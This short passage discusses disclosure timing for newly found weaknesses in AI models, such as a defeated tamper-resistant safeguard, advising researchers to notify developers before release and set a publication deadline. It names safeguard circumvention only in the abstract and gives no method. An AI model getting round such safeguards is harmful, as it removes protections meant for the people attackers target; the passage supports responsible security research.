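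Delaying publication of a new weakness is worthwhile if somebody can act on the finding during the delay. A researcher who defeats a new tamper-resistant safeguard before the model's release can tell the developer, who can still retrain the model or keep the weights private. The researcher should set a publication date so that the developer can't delay disclosure indefinitely by not replying. Once the weights are public, the main remaining reason to wait is to give people attackers might target time to prepare.
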